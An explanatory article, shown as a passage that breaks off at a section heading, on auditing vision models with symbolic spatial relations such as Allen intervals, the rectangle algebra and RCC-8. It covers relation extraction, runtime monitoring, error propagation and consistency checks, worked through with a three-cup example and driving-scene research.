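# Checking vision models with symbolic spatial relations

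## What is a symbolic layer over a vision model, and what would an auditor check with it?

A symbolic layer is a program that turns what a vision model finds in an image into statements such as "the cup is left of the plate", then tests those statements against written rules. The vision model is usually a neural network, with a very large number of learned values that nobody can read directly. The statements and rules are short and use ordinary words, so even a person who did not build the model can audit them, which means examining them, disputing them, and tracing a wrong result back to the step where it arose.

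### From image to verdict

A vision model receives an image as a grid of pixel values, converts the grid into learned features (long lists of internal activations), and computes its perception output from those features. This output takes a few standard forms. A *box* is the smallest upright rectangle that encloses an object, stored as four numbers. A *mask* is the set of pixels that the model assigns to the object, so unlike a box, it follows the object's outline. A *track* is a series of boxes, one per video frame, that the model attributes to the same object. Detectors usually add a class label ("cup") and a confidence score. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and outputs text, so the symbolic layer has to extract the spatial claims from its sentences.

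The remaining steps use ordinary code. A *predicate* is a named test that one or more objects pass or fail, such as cup(A), left-of(A, B) or between(B, A, C). Predicates over two or more objects are relations, and the layer computes them mostly by comparing coordinates. A rule combines predicates into a requirement, such as "no two cups overlap". The result is a pass or a fail, and a useful result also lists the objects that broke the rule.

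In *Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations* (2024), Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues built most of this chain for road scenes. Their graph has one node for each detected object and an edge between any two objects that appear together in at least one frame. Each edge carries named relations for relative position, distance, direction and motion, and the program extends the graph as new frames arrive. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, the most crowded frames held 160 objects, and adding such a frame took less than 50 milliseconds. Where the chain would use written rules, they used a trained classifier to explain driving actions.

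The relations are much older than the detectors. Allen (1983), in *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals*, wanted programs to reason about events whose order is known but whose dates are not. Reasoning about space this way proved harder. Cohn and Renz (2008) recount in *Qualitative Spatial Representation and Reasoning* that early attempts went so badly that Forbus and colleagues proposed a "poverty conjecture", which holds that no purely qualitative method of spatial reasoning exists. Work in the following decade weakened that conjecture. *A Spatial Logic based on Regions and Connection* (Randell, Cui and Cohn, 1992) gave a vocabulary for contact and containment, and *A New Tractable Subclass of the Rectangle Algebra* (Balbiani, Condotta and del Cerro, 1999) studied efficient reasoning with relations between rectangles. Computer vision researchers were using such relations to describe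 scenes well before today's neural detectors, and the relations were combined with neural networks later. Belmecheri and colleagues cite a 2021 driving system by Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan that combines vision with logical inference.

### Three cups in a row

For example, an image might show three cups, A, B and C, on a shelf. Each is 4 pixels wide, and their centres lie at x = 10, 20 and 30, so A's bounding box runs from x = 8 to x = 12, B's from 18 to 22 and C's from 28 to 32. The cups are the same height and stand at the same level, so their boxes span the same vertical range.

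Allen designed his relations for time intervals, but they apply to any interval on a line, including the horizontal extent of a cup. He first compared endpoints to define five relations. He then split "during" into three, according to whether the two intervals share a start, an end, or neither, and added the inverses, for a total of thirteen. Sliding cup A to the right until it passes in front of B produces some of these relations. The rest require something narrower than a cup, such as a sticker 2 pixels wide on the front of B.

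| Relation of X to Y | Inverse | Condition | Example, with cup B (18 to 22) as Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| before | after | X ends before Y begins | cup A where it stands, 8 to 12 |
| meets | met by | X ends exactly where Y begins | cup A moved to 14 to 18 |
| overlaps | overlapped by | X begins first and ends inside Y | cup A moved to 16 to 20 |
| starts | started by | same beginning, X ends first | sticker at 18 to 20 |
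| during | contains | X begins later and ends earlier | sticker at 19 to 21 |
| finishes | finished by | X begins later, same end | sticker at 20 to 22 |
| equals | equals | both ends coincide | cup A moved to 18 to 22 |

The *rectangle algebra* uses one Allen relation for each of a picture's two axes. Cup A's relation to cup B is (before, equals), because A's box comes before B's horizontally and covers the same vertical range. B's relation to A is (after, equals). Each axis has thirteen possible relations, so there are 13 × 13 = 169 pairs, and any two boxes stand in exactly one of them. Everyday words are less precise, so someone has to decide which pairs each word covers. If "left of" means that one box ends at or before the point where the other begins, whatever their vertical relation, it covers 26 of the 169 pairs.

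The vocabulary that grew out of the work of Randell and colleagues records only contact and containment, not direction. In its common version, *RCC-8* (for region connection calculus), two regions stand in one of eight relations. They may be disconnected, as A and B are, or externally connected, which means that they touch without sharing any interior, as when A moves to 14 to 18. They may partially overlap or be equal. One may be a proper part of the other, either touching its boundary from inside (a tangential proper part) or not (a non-tangential proper part). Each of these last two relations has an inverse, which describes how the larger region relates to the smaller one. If there is room above and below the sticker on cup B before B's rim and base, the sticker is a tangential proper part at 18 to 20 and a non-tangential proper part at 19 to 21.

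An auditor has to choose what counts as touching. Cohn, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Reasoning about Topological and Cardinal Direction Relations Between 2-Dimensional Spatial Objects*, distinguish a weak definition, under which a single shared point is enough, from a strong one, under which the regions must share at least a stretch of line. The same choice arises in image processing when deciding whether diagonal pixels count as neighbours. Two boxes that meet only at a corner are externally connected under the weak definition and disconnected under the strong one, so whether they break a rule against touching depends on the definition used.

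The rectangle relation between two boxes determines the RCC-8 relation between the boxes, but often not the one between the objects inside them. Cohn and colleagues give the example of the video game Angry Birds, where the supplied vision software returns only a bounding box and a category for each object. The blocks are solid, so they can touch or be apart but never overlap, while their boxes can have any of the 169 rectangle relations. A rule against overlap that is right for masks will raise false alarms when the layer applies it to the boxes of two leaning planks.

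Allen's relations, the rectangle algebra and RCC-8 are all *relation calculi*. A relation calculus is a fixed set of relations, exactly one of which holds between any two objects, with rules for reversing and combining them. *A Survey of Qualitative Spatial and Temporal Calculi* (Dylla, Lee and colleagues, 2016) lists forty families of these calculi and shows why it matters that exactly one relation holds. If a calculus for points on a line had only "less than or equal" and "greater than or equal", two coinciding points would have two correct descriptions. If it had only "less than" and "greater than", coinciding points would have no description, and the standard reasoning procedure would declare a possible arrangement contradictory. To an auditor, that would look like an error in the vision model, although the missing relation caused it.

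If two boxes nearly touch and the detector can place an edge only to within a pixel, the layer can record the uncertainty as a set of possible relations, {before, meets, overlaps}. The layer loses more detail by deliberately leaving out distances. Cup A is before cup B whether the gap between them is 6 pixels or 1, so checking a rule about even spacing requires the coordinates.

Suppose the layer has a rule that the cups stand in a row and no two of them touch. The boxes above satisfy it. If the detector returns 10 to 22 for cup B in the next photograph, A and B partially overlap, so the rule fails and the layer reports that pair. The auditor can compare the two boxes with the photograph and see that B's box includes a shadow. If the boxes were right, the auditor would next check the code that computes the relation, and then the rule itself, since somebody may have pushed two cups together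 on purpose. Each step after the perception output leaves a record that a person can inspect in this way. The learned features behind the box are also available, but only as unlabeled numbers.

### What an auditor may want to know

An auditor can use a symbolic layer to check whether a model's outputs agree with one another. A VLM might describe the shelf by placing cup A left of B, B left of C, and C left of A. No arrangement along a line satisfies all three claims, so the auditor can tell that at least one is false without seeing the photograph. This is the easiest test a symbolic layer offers because it needs no correct answers to compare against, but a model can easily pass it while being wrong. If the true order is A, B, C, a detector that swaps the labels of A and C reports C left of B and B left of A, which is consistent. A detector that misses cup B altogether also gives consistent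 output.

**Do the outputs agree with an independent measurement?** The auditor needs a second source, such as a ruler on the shelf, a laser scan, or boxes drawn by a person who has not seen the model's. Any of these exposes the exchanged labels and the missing cup, but the auditor can miss small position errors by comparing only relations. Suppose the detector puts B's centre at 15 when it is really at 20. B's box then runs from 13 to 17, still after A and before C, and every Allen, rectangle and RCC-8 relation in the scene stays the same. The auditor would find perfect agreement when comparing relations, but comparing coordinates would show an error of 5 pixels, more than the width of a cup. The source also has to be truly independent, since a second detector trained on the same photographs may well repeat the first one's mistakes.

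**Do the outputs explain why the model answered as it did?** A correct answer doesn't show how the model computed it. Suppose a VLM is asked which of three cups is in the middle and answers "B". Measurement confirms the answer, and it is consistent with the model's other claims. The network may have located all three cups and compared their positions, or it may have chosen B because B is red and the middle cup was red in most of its training photographs. Both computations produce the same answer, so checking the answer alone can't distinguish them. The auditor has to repaint the cup or intervene on the learned features, then see whether the answer changes.

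A relational description can fit an action well without showing what led the driving software to choose it. Belmecheri and colleagues trained random forests (collections of decision trees) on 595 scenes with labelled actions and tested them on 255 others. To explain an action, the classifier scores each pair of the acting vehicle and another object by how well their recent relations fit that action, and the best-scoring pair becomes the explanation. In their example, a car stops at an intersection in a parking lot, and the method picks out another car that is approaching it. That is a sensible reason to stop, but the score comes from a classifier trained on scenes and action labels, not from the process that actually chose to stop. Belmecheri and colleagues accurately call the result "a rationalization, considering an external perspective". A passenger may find it useful, but an engineer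 who wants to know what the driving software responded to would need other evidence.

### Monitoring and proof

An auditor can also ask which outputs a passed test covers. *Runtime monitoring* tests a rule on each actual output, or on a recorded stream of outputs. A monitor on the shelf camera would check every frame for touching cups and report the frames that fail. It works with any model because it needs just the outputs, but its result covers only the frames it has processed.

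Monitoring after the event requires saved outputs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events over their lifetime. Under the July 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems classified as high-risk under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices.

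*Formal verification* means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For the shelf, the property might be that the detector places A before B, and the set might be every image that differs from one photograph by at most 2 grey levels at each pixel. Even if the photograph is only 40 pixels square, each of its 1,600 pixels can take up to five values, so the set can contain up to 5 to the power 1,600 images. That is too many to test one at a time, so a proof has to track whole ranges of pixel values through the network. This requires access to the network's weights, which a monitor does not need. The guarantee covers only the stated set. If someone moves the lamp and the shadows change by 30 grey levels, the proof no longer applies, but the monitor still tests each frame.

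The symbolic layer can produce a different kind of proof. When a reasoner shows that the VLM's three left-of claims cannot all be true, it proves this for every possible arrangement of three cups on a line. But the proof is about the claims, and would be the same if a person had made them. Proving something about the detector requires a mathematical description of the detector.

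## How are spatial relations extracted from a vision model's outputs?

A symbolic layer can obtain a relation such as left-of in three ways. It can apply a geometric rule to boxes or masks, run a classifier trained to predict relations, or ask a VLM. With a rule, an auditor can recompute the relation from the coordinates and the formula. A classifier gives the auditor a score, and a VLM gives a sentence. Many systems combine these methods, so the auditor needs to know which one produced each relation.

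### Geometric rules on boxes and masks

A rule can extract a relation between two bounding boxes, such as (before, equals) for cups A and B, just by comparing their coordinates. An auditor who has the two boxes can repeat the comparison by hand and will get the same answer.

A looser definition of left-of compares only the centres of the boxes. If cup A slides to 16 to 20, its centre is at 18 and B's is at 20, so A is still left of B by this definition but not by the earlier one. In *An integrated cognitive model of visuospatial relation tracking*, Khemlani, Bio and Trafton asked 100 people yes-or-no questions about pairs of lettered circles on a screen, such as whether the H ball was above the W ball. The answers matched mathematical definitions of left, right, above and below 94% of the time. Coordinate rules therefore fit these words well for two small circles on a flat display. The words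 become ambiguous when objects have a front and a back or stand behind one another, and the experiment included no such objects.

With masks, the program compares sets of pixels. It first checks whether the two objects share any pixels. If they don't, it checks whether any pixel of one object is next to a pixel of the other, which separates "externally connected" from "disconnected". If they do, it checks whether the masks coincide or one lies wholly inside the other and, in the second case, whether the inner mask reaches the outer one's edge. These tests distinguish all eight RCC-8 relations. A single stray pixel can change the result, so programmers often require a minimum number of shared pixels to record an overlap, and the auditor needs to know that minimum. Some segmentation models assign each pixel to exactly one object, so their masks can never overlap.

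Rules can also use quantities that the relation calculi discard. Three objects with centres x1, x2 and x3, in that order, are *evenly spaced* if

|(x2 − x1) − (x3 − x2)| ≤ e,

where e is a tolerance in pixels. The standard calculi have no such relation, because it compares two distances. Cups at 10, 20 and 30 give a difference of 0. If the detector puts B at 15, the gaps are 5 and 15 and the difference is 10. The difference is always twice the distance from B to the midpoint between A and C, so a tolerance of 3 pixels lets B sit at most 1.5 pixels off the midpoint. The right tolerance depends on the camera: if it moves back until the cups look half as large, the same shelf produces half the difference.

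Khemlani and colleagues laid a grid over the image to make their rules less sensitive to small position errors. An object detector supplies the boxes, and the program puts each object's label in the cell that holds most of its area. It can then delete empty rows and columns and read the relations from the remaining cells. Moving a cup by one pixel usually leaves it in the same cell, so its relations do not change. However, the grid does not record the order of objects within a cell. The cell size that best fitted the human answers was 70 pixels, which is large enough that one cell could hold three cups.

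### The Qualitative Explainable Graph

The road-scene graph described earlier applies the rule route to hundreds of objects at a time. *Acquiring Qualitative Explainable Graphs for Automated Driving Scene Interpretation* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2023) introduced it using only the rectangle algebra. A detector and a tracker supply the boxes for each frame. For every pair of objects in the frame, the program starts with all 169 possible rectangle relations and eliminates candidates through yes-or-no queries, which another program answers from the boxes. It then labels the edge between the two objects with the remaining relation and the frame number.

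Checking all 169 candidate relations for every pair took up to 4 seconds in the most crowded frames, while the query procedure never took more than 40 milliseconds. In a four-frame example, the relation of the ego car (the car carrying the sensors) to another vehicle is (before, after) in frame 2 and (contains, after) in frame 3. The frames are half a second apart, so the graph doesn't include the moments when the two horizontal extents met and overlapped.

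The following year, Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations*, put relations from four calculi on each edge. Suppose that, on a map seen from above, an ego car 2 metres wide and 4 metres long has just moved 2 metres forward, so that its centre is now at (0, 0). A pedestrian stands still at (3.3, 8), in a box 0.6 metres square. The edge between them would carry these relations:

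| Calculus | What the program compares | Relation of car and pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rectangle algebra | the ends of the two boxes on each axis | (before, before) |
| Qualitative distance calculus | the distance between centres, here 8.7 metres, with fixed thresholds | close, if the thresholds are 5, 10 and 20 metres |
| Qualitative trajectory calculus | positions in two successive frames | the car approaches, the pedestrian is stationary |
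| Star calculus with four sectors | the direction from one object to the other | the pedestrian is in the car's front right quarter |

An auditor with the boxes and the thresholds can recompute every entry. The thresholds are easy to overlook because the relations' names look self-explanatory. *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2025) uses the distance classes very close, close, far and very far. A related system from the same year uses very close, close, normal and far, so "far" may not mean the same distance in both. "Stationary" also needs a threshold, because the measured centre of a motionless pedestrian moves slightly from frame to frame.

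This check needs the objects' boxes as well as the graph, because the relations can't be recomputed without the coordinates. The boxes take little space, since a frame with 76 objects has only 76 boxes, compared with 2,850 pairs. In 2023 Belmecheri and colleagues suggested storing graphs instead of raw sensor data, which reduced 43.3 gigabytes to 3. Their graphs came from the object annotations supplied with nuScenes rather than a live detector's output, so they show that the geometry works but not how a detector's mistakes would affect it.

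### Testing the graph's explanations

The nuScenes collection does not record what the car was doing, so Belmecheri and colleagues derived five action labels from its motion. A car whose speed and acceleration are both near zero gets the label "stop", and one with a high enough turning rate gets a steering label. As written, the condition on acceleration for "accelerate" requires only that the vector's length be above zero, which is also true of a braking car. Every pair of objects in the scene then gets the car's label, including pairs unrelated to the action.

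They trained two kinds of classifier on chains of relations from five successive frames. A one-class classifier learns from examples of a single action and accepts whatever resembles them. Isolation forests, the tree-based method they recommend, accepted between 88% and 93% of the held-out examples of each action. Precision was 100% for all four methods and all five actions. A test set that contains only examples of the target action always gives this result, because it contains nothing for the classifier to accept wrongly.

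Classifiers that had to choose among the five actions did badly. A random forest found between 22% and 39% of the examples of each action, and when it predicted "cruising" it was right 1.6% of the time. Belmecheri and colleagues blame noise, including interactions that occur with every action, such as passing a queue of stationary cars. These interactions are also a problem for the explanations, because a relation that occurs with every action cannot explain why the car chose one of them. The researchers also trained isolation forests on data from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and tested them on data from Boston, where it keeps right. The acceptance rates hardly changed. Belmecheri and colleagues conclude that the relations transfer between regions, but a classifier that accepts almost everything would produce the same figures.

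The 2025 paper used a better reference, labels from people who had marked which objects mattered to the ego car. On 2,465 graphs, Belmecheri and colleagues compared the earlier random forest, which takes one pair of objects at a time, with a graph neural network, which takes the whole graph. The graph neural network found 63% of the relevant objects, but fewer than 18% of the objects it flagged were relevant. The random forest found 72%, but 9% of the objects it flagged were relevant. An explanation drawn from entirely correct relations can therefore still point mostly to irrelevant objects.

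The graph covers moving road users but leaves out traffic lights, signs and the road itself, so when a car stops at a red light, the method can only identify another road user as the cause. The relations are still useful for finding faults. In one nuScenes scene, the method flagged a stationary pedestrian whose box lay inside the ego car's box. An auditor who looked up the two boxes would probably find an error in one of them.

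### Classifiers that predict relations

Rules need positions in the right coordinate system, which a single ordinary camera image does not supply directly. A classifier can instead learn to predict the relations from the image. *QualiNet* (Belmecheri, 2025) trains a network to predict the relations that a view from above would show. A detector finds the objects, and a mask marks their pixels to focus the network on them. ResNet-152, a standard image network, extracts features from the image, and a small classifier uses them to predict a rectangle relation and a distance class between the ego car and each detected object. The training labels came from the program that builds the Qualitative Explainable Graph, so the network learns to reproduce the geometric rules without depth measurements.

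In the original data, 42% of the distance labels were "far" and 3% were "very close", so a network could have scored 42% by always answering "far". Belmecheri augmented the data until every relation had about 500 examples. The network's top prediction was then right about 91% of the time for rectangle relations and 80% for distance, though the distance results for the six separate cameras average closer to 78%. If the test images were balanced in the same way as the training images, these figures give every relation equal weight, even though "far" is much more common in real traffic. Accuracy fell by 15% for objects smaller than 50 pixels, and the network was also sensitive to errors in the detector's output.

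QualiNet predicts relations only between the ego car and each other object. It derives the rest by composition, which uses two objects' relations to a third to work out which relations between them are possible. Composition often leaves several possibilities. For example, if a bus and a cyclist are both to the right of the ego car, either could be further right. Belmecheri reports that 92% of the predicted graphs were free of contradictions. But rectangle relations from one car to each of its neighbours can never contradict one another, so the contradictions in the other 8% must have some further cause, which the paper does not identify.

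An auditor with the image and the network's weights can rerun a classifier and get the same score, but cannot work out the score by hand or say which step produced it. The practical way to check the score is to measure the objects independently, compute the relation from those measurements using a rule, and compare the result with the classifier's output.

Turning a classifier's scores into relations requires a threshold. Wu and Yu (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, built a planner for a robot arm that stacks objects on a table. Their network gives each possible statement, such as On(A, B) or LeftOf(A, B), a confidence between 0 and 1. For each relation, they tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on held-out scenes and kept the one with the best F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted relations that are true) and recall (the share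 of true relations that the network predicts). The best thresholds were 0.5 for On and 0.3 for LeftOf, CloseTo and Clear. The overall F1 score was 0.68 with these separate thresholds and 0.28 with a single fixed one. The same network's measured performance can therefore depend heavily on the thresholds, and an auditor who has the raw scores can recompute the relations with different ones.

Wu and Yu also added a geometric check to On. If A is on B, A should be more than 0.02 units higher than B and within 0.15 units of it horizontally. When a predicted On fails this test, the program multiplies its confidence by 0.5 or 0.1, depending on how badly it fails. Since confidence never exceeds 1, the reduced score is at most 0.5. If the program applies the threshold afterwards, it rejects every On that fails the check, but passing the check doesn't raise a score that was too low.

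During planning, a statement counts as settled if its confidence is above 0.7 or below 0.3. Otherwise, the planner can move the camera closer or push an obstacle aside to look again. In a test with models of household objects, these extra looks raised the success rate from 78% to 88%. The training scenes were synthetic, and during training the network received object positions from the physics simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate.

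### Relations predicted from object names

Relations such as "on" and "holding" are harder to define by rule than "left of". A cup whose bounding box is just above a table's may be on the table or in someone's hand in front of it. Researchers therefore trained classifiers on photographs in which people had labelled the relations. These classifiers produce a *scene graph*, with objects as nodes and relations as edges. Early ones relied heavily on which objects were present to predict the relations between them.

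Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Motifs*, measured how well the names of two objects predict the relation between them in Visual Genome, a large collection of labelled photographs. The most common relation for a given pair of names was correct 70% of the time, and the five most common included the correct one 97% of the time. Their baseline, which looks up the most common relation for each pair of detected objects and ignores the rest of the image, beat the best earlier systems by an average of 1.4 points of recall. Their own, stronger model also uses the lookup, adding a fixed bias for the two names to a score that it computes from the image. According to *Learning Visual Commonsense for Robust Scene Graph Generation* (2020), such a bias can change a correct answer to a more frequent one, for example from a person "holding" a hat to "wearing" it.

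Standard tests did not expose this because their photographs had the same regularities. In *SpatialSense*, Yang, Russakovsky and Deng (2019) found that 89% of the Visual Genome relations involving a table put something "on" it. They built a harder test by asking people to find relations that would fool a program given only the objects' names and positions in the image. The test has 17,498 statements about 11,569 photographs, with equal numbers of true and false statements for each relation. The leading relation classifiers of the time did about as well on it as simple baselines that used object names or 2D positions.

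*CAGE-SGG* (Guang, Liu et al., 2026) reports that larger models still have this problem. Scene-graph systems based on VLMs can describe relations in free wording, but they may still report a cup on a table because cups and tables usually appear together, even if a person is holding the cup. Guang and colleagues train their system with a test that an auditor can also apply to other systems. Editing the table out of the image should lower the score for "cup on table", while changing only the background should leave it about the same. If removing the table barely changes the score, the score probably came from the object names.

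A geometric rule for left-of doesn't use the object names, so it cannot make this mistake, although the detector that supplies its boxes might. An auditor can estimate the size of the problem in a trained relation classifier with little work by building the lookup table that Zellers and colleagues used. If the classifier is no more accurate than the table, its relations add no information beyond the class labels.

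### Asking a VLM

Querying a VLM needs the least programming. The layer turns a relation into a question, such as "Is cup A to the left of cup B?", sends it to the VLM with the image, and reads "yes" or "no" from the reply. An auditor can repeat the question, rephrase it, or ask whether B is to the right of A, but has no intermediate quantity to recompute. Even the same question may get a different reply if the model samples its words at random or its provider has updated it.

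Kamali, Premsri and colleagues (2026) tested in *SATURN* how far such answers can be trusted. They rendered scenes with known geometry and gave each model a written description of an arrangement, for example that object 1 is a blue minivan and is to the left of object 2. The model had to say whether the images matched the whole description, which could contain several relations. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The VLMs tested date from early 2026 or before. The best of them reached 76%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 75% and GPT-5.1 reached 71%. Four smaller models trained specially for spatial tasks scored 37% to 49%.

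Much of the difficulty comes from the *frame of reference*, the point of view from which a word such as "left" applies. "Left of the car" can mean left as the camera sees it or left for someone sitting in the car. *Keep it SymPL* (Jang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that VLMs do well from the observer's viewpoint and worse from the viewpoint of an object in the scene. In the tests by Kamali and colleagues, one of the strongest VLMs was 62% accurate from a single camera's viewpoint and 33% accurate from an object's. An auditor who finds a wrong "yes" cannot tell from the reply whether the VLM mislocated an object or used the wrong frame.

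### Soft predicates from a chosen viewpoint

SATURN, the system that Kamali and colleagues built, makes the frame explicit. It uses a VLM to work out which objects a question is about, and other networks to locate them and estimate their positions and orientations in three dimensions. Geometry takes over from there. For objects i and j at positions x_i and x_j, and a viewpoint a whose orientation is the rotation matrix R_a, the program computes

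Δ = R_aᵀ (x_i − x_j),

which is the displacement from j to i in the viewpoint's own coordinates. On the shelf, cup A is 10 units to the left of cup B for the camera. For a person looking from behind the shelf, the rotation reverses the sign, and A is 10 units to the right. The viewpoint can be a camera, an object or an imaginary viewer, and the same formula covers all of them.

The program then converts the displacement into a *soft predicate*, a score between 0 and 1 instead of a plain true or false:

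S = σ((h − m) / τ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and h measures the evidence for the relation, such as how far to the left A is. The score passes 0.5 when h exceeds the margin m, and the temperature τ controls how steeply the score rises around that margin. With m = 0 and τ = 2 pixels, a cup 10 pixels to the left has a left-of score of 0.99, one 3 pixels to the left has 0.82, and one at the same position has 0.5.

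A language model writes a short program that combines the scores to answer the question. The program computes "and" as the minimum of the two scores. If A is left of B with a score of 0.99 and B is left of C with a score of 0.82, the left-to-right order A, B, C gets 0.82. This minimum is not a probability, since two independent claims that each hold with probability 0.9 both hold with probability 0.81, while their minimum is 0.9.

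Keeping the scores soft until the end raised accuracy from 79.1% to 89.6% when Kamali and colleagues compared soft scores with scores rounded to 0 or 1. Both versions used the same reasoning on the same scenes, and the task was to find an object from a description with several relations. Rounding probably hurts because a score of 0 permanently eliminates the right object, whereas an object with a score of 0.45 can still be chosen if later evidence supports it. A rule that must end in pass or fail still needs a threshold, but it can apply it once, to the final score.

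Because each stage leaves a record, Kamali and colleagues could trace failures on a set of real images to the earliest step that went wrong. About 34% of these failures began with finding the objects, 23% with reconstructing the scene or the camera's position, 19% with the VLM's judgements about the objects' properties, and 13% with interpreting the question. Only 7% began with the generated program. On the rendered scenes, supplying the true geometry raised accuracy from 83% to 96%. An auditor can recompute every spatial score from the saved positions, orientations, margins and temperatures, and should focus mostly on checking the positions. SATURN took a median of 91 seconds per question on the real images, compared with 12 seconds for asking the same kind of VLM directly.

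### How position errors become relation errors

How often a small error in position changes a relation can be worked out for the shelf. Suppose the detector's error in each cup's centre is independent and Gaussian, with standard deviation s. The measured distance from A to B is the true distance d plus the difference between two errors, and that difference has standard deviation √2 s, or about 1.41 s. The measured order is wrong when the total falls below zero, which happens with probability

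Φ(−d / (1.41 s)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z.

For s = 2 pixels and cups 10 pixels apart, the order flips about 0.02% of the time. If the errors in successive frames were independent, a monitor on a 25-frame-per-second camera would report a false reversal about once every three minutes. When one cup partly hides another and their centres are 3 pixels apart, the order flips 14% of the time, or more than three times a second.

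Even spacing is much more fragile. The difference between the two gaps equals 2·x2 − x1 − x3, so the middle cup's error counts double. Its variance is 4s² + s² + s² = 6s², which gives a standard deviation of 2.45 s, or 4.9 pixels when s = 2. A perfectly even row passes a 3-pixel tolerance only about 46% of the time. Raising the tolerance helps the even row but also lets uneven rows through, such as one in which cup B really stands at 15 instead of 20:

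| Tolerance e | Even row passes | Row with B 5 pixels out of place passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 pixels | 46% | 7% |
| 5 pixels | 69% | 15% |
| 9.6 pixels | 95% | 47% |

No tolerance makes this rule reliable at s = 2. To pass 95% of even rows with a tolerance of 3 pixels, the detector's error would have to fall to about 0.6 pixels. Averaging each position over 11 frames would reduce it that far if the cups stood still and the errors were independent, but a detector often repeats an error across frames, for instance by including the same shadow in a box. An error that shifts all three boxes equally, such as a 4-pixel shift from a jolt to the camera, changes neither the order nor the spacing difference.

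Errors in the boxes most affect relations that require exact equality. The vertical relation between any two of the cups should be "equals". If the top and bottom edges of each box have independent errors of 2 pixels and the detector rounds to whole pixels, two tops coincide about 14% of the time, and tops and bottoms both coincide only about 2% of the time. In the other 98% of frames, the program records another relation, such as "overlaps" or "during". A usable rule has to treat edges within a few pixels of each other as equal, so the auditor also has to know that tolerance.

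The auditor can measure s by drawing boxes by hand on a sample of images and comparing their centres with the detector's. The auditor can also use s to set the temperature τ of a soft predicate. With no margin and τ at about 0.83 s, the left-of score roughly equals the probability that the measured order is correct, assuming all true distances were equally likely beforehand. For s = 2 pixels and a measured distance of 3 pixels, both are about 86%.

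## What errors can consistency between relations reveal?

If a detector places a box a few pixels off, it can produce a wrong relation that looks plausible on its own. Without a second measurement, an auditor can still check the relations against one another, because some combinations are impossible in any arrangement of objects. How much this check reveals depends on where the relations came from.

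### Composition and path consistency

A *composition table* lists the relations that can hold between A and C, given the relation of A to B and that of B to C. One of the smallest covers points on a line, such as the centres of the three cups. Here < means "left of" and > means "right of":

| | B < C | B = C | B > C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A < B** | A < C | A < C | any |
| **A = B** | A < C | A = C | A > C |
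| **A > B** | any | A > C | A > C |

The two "any" entries mark cases where composition gives no information, as with the bus and the cyclist that were both to the right of the ego car. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Spatial Relations through Constraint-Aware Prompting* (2025) describes such a case, in which a GPT model tried to compare the positions of a cabinet and a wall by using a refrigerator to the right of both.

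The composition table for Allen's thirteen relations has 169 entries, many of which list several possible relations. Dylla and colleagues give an example from RCC-5, a coarser version of RCC-8 that ignores whether regions touch. If A is separate from B, and B partially overlaps C, then A may be separate from C, partially overlap it or lie inside it. A cannot equal or contain C, because part of C lies in B and no part of A does. Relations among three objects, such as "between", are harder to handle because the objects can be reordered in five ways, compared with one for a two-object relation such as left-of, and because there is no single natural way to compose them.

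*Path consistency* applies the table to a whole scene. The program starts with a set of possible relations for each pair of objects, which is {<, =, >} if nothing is known. For any three objects, it composes the A–B set with the B–C set and deletes from the A–C set any relation not in the result. It repeats this for all triples until no set changes. According to *Algebraic Properties of Qualitative Spatio-Temporal Calculi* (2013), the procedure removes only impossible cases, so an empty set proves a contradiction. In some calculi, but not all, every contradiction produces an empty set. With Allen's relations, this is guaranteed if every pair has exactly one relation. If pairs can have arbitrary sets of relations, the network may have no solution even when no set becomes empty.

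### Three claims that cannot all be true

Suppose a separate classifier is used for each pair of cups, and the three outputs are that A is left of B, B is left of C, and C is left of A. By the table, the first two outputs leave only A < C. The third leaves only A > C, so no possible relation between A and C remains.

The same contradiction appears in arithmetic if each claim requires a gap of at least one unit:

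x_A − x_B ≤ −1
x_B − x_C ≤ −1
x_C − x_A ≤ −1

The left sides cancel when added, which gives 0 ≤ −3. The size of the unit does not matter, because any arrangement in the right order can be stretched until its gaps are large enough.

With hundreds of claims, a program can find such contradictions using the Bellman-Ford algorithm, a standard method for computing shortest routes. Each inequality x_i − x_j ≤ −1 becomes an arrow from j to i with length −1, and every object starts with the value 0. In each round, the program goes through all the arrows. For each one, it adds the arrow's length to the value at its start, and if the sum is smaller than the value at its end, the sum replaces that value. If the claims about n objects are consistent, the values stop changing after at most n − 1 rounds. A change in round n proves that there is a *negative cycle*, a loop of arrows whose lengths add up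 to less than zero.

| Round | Values of A, B, C with all three claims | Values without "C is left of A" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1, −1, −2 | −1, −1, 0 |
| 2 | −2, −3, −3 | −2, −1, 0 |
| 3 | −4, −4, −5 | −2, −1, 0 |

Without the last claim, the values settle and give a valid arrangement of the cups, but with it they keep falling, because the loop from A to C to B and back to A has length −3. The auditor can read the three conflicting claims from the loop's arrows. The arrows don't show which claim is false, since withdrawing any one of them removes the contradiction.

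Many errors produce no contradiction. If the true order is A, B, C and only the A–B classifier is wrong, the claims describe the order B, A, C, which is possible. Only two of the eight combinations of answers are contradictory, and they occur when just the A–C answer is wrong or when just the other two are. If each classifier independently makes a mistake 10% of the time, at least one is wrong in 27% of cases, but the claims contradict one another in only 9%. The check therefore detects about a third of the faulty sets. Adding objects makes random errors easier to detect. Six objects have 15 pairs and 32,768 combinations of answers, of which only 720 are consistent. However, if the only error is reversing a pair of neighbours, the answers remain consistent no matter how many objects there are.

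### Relations from one set of coordinates never conflict

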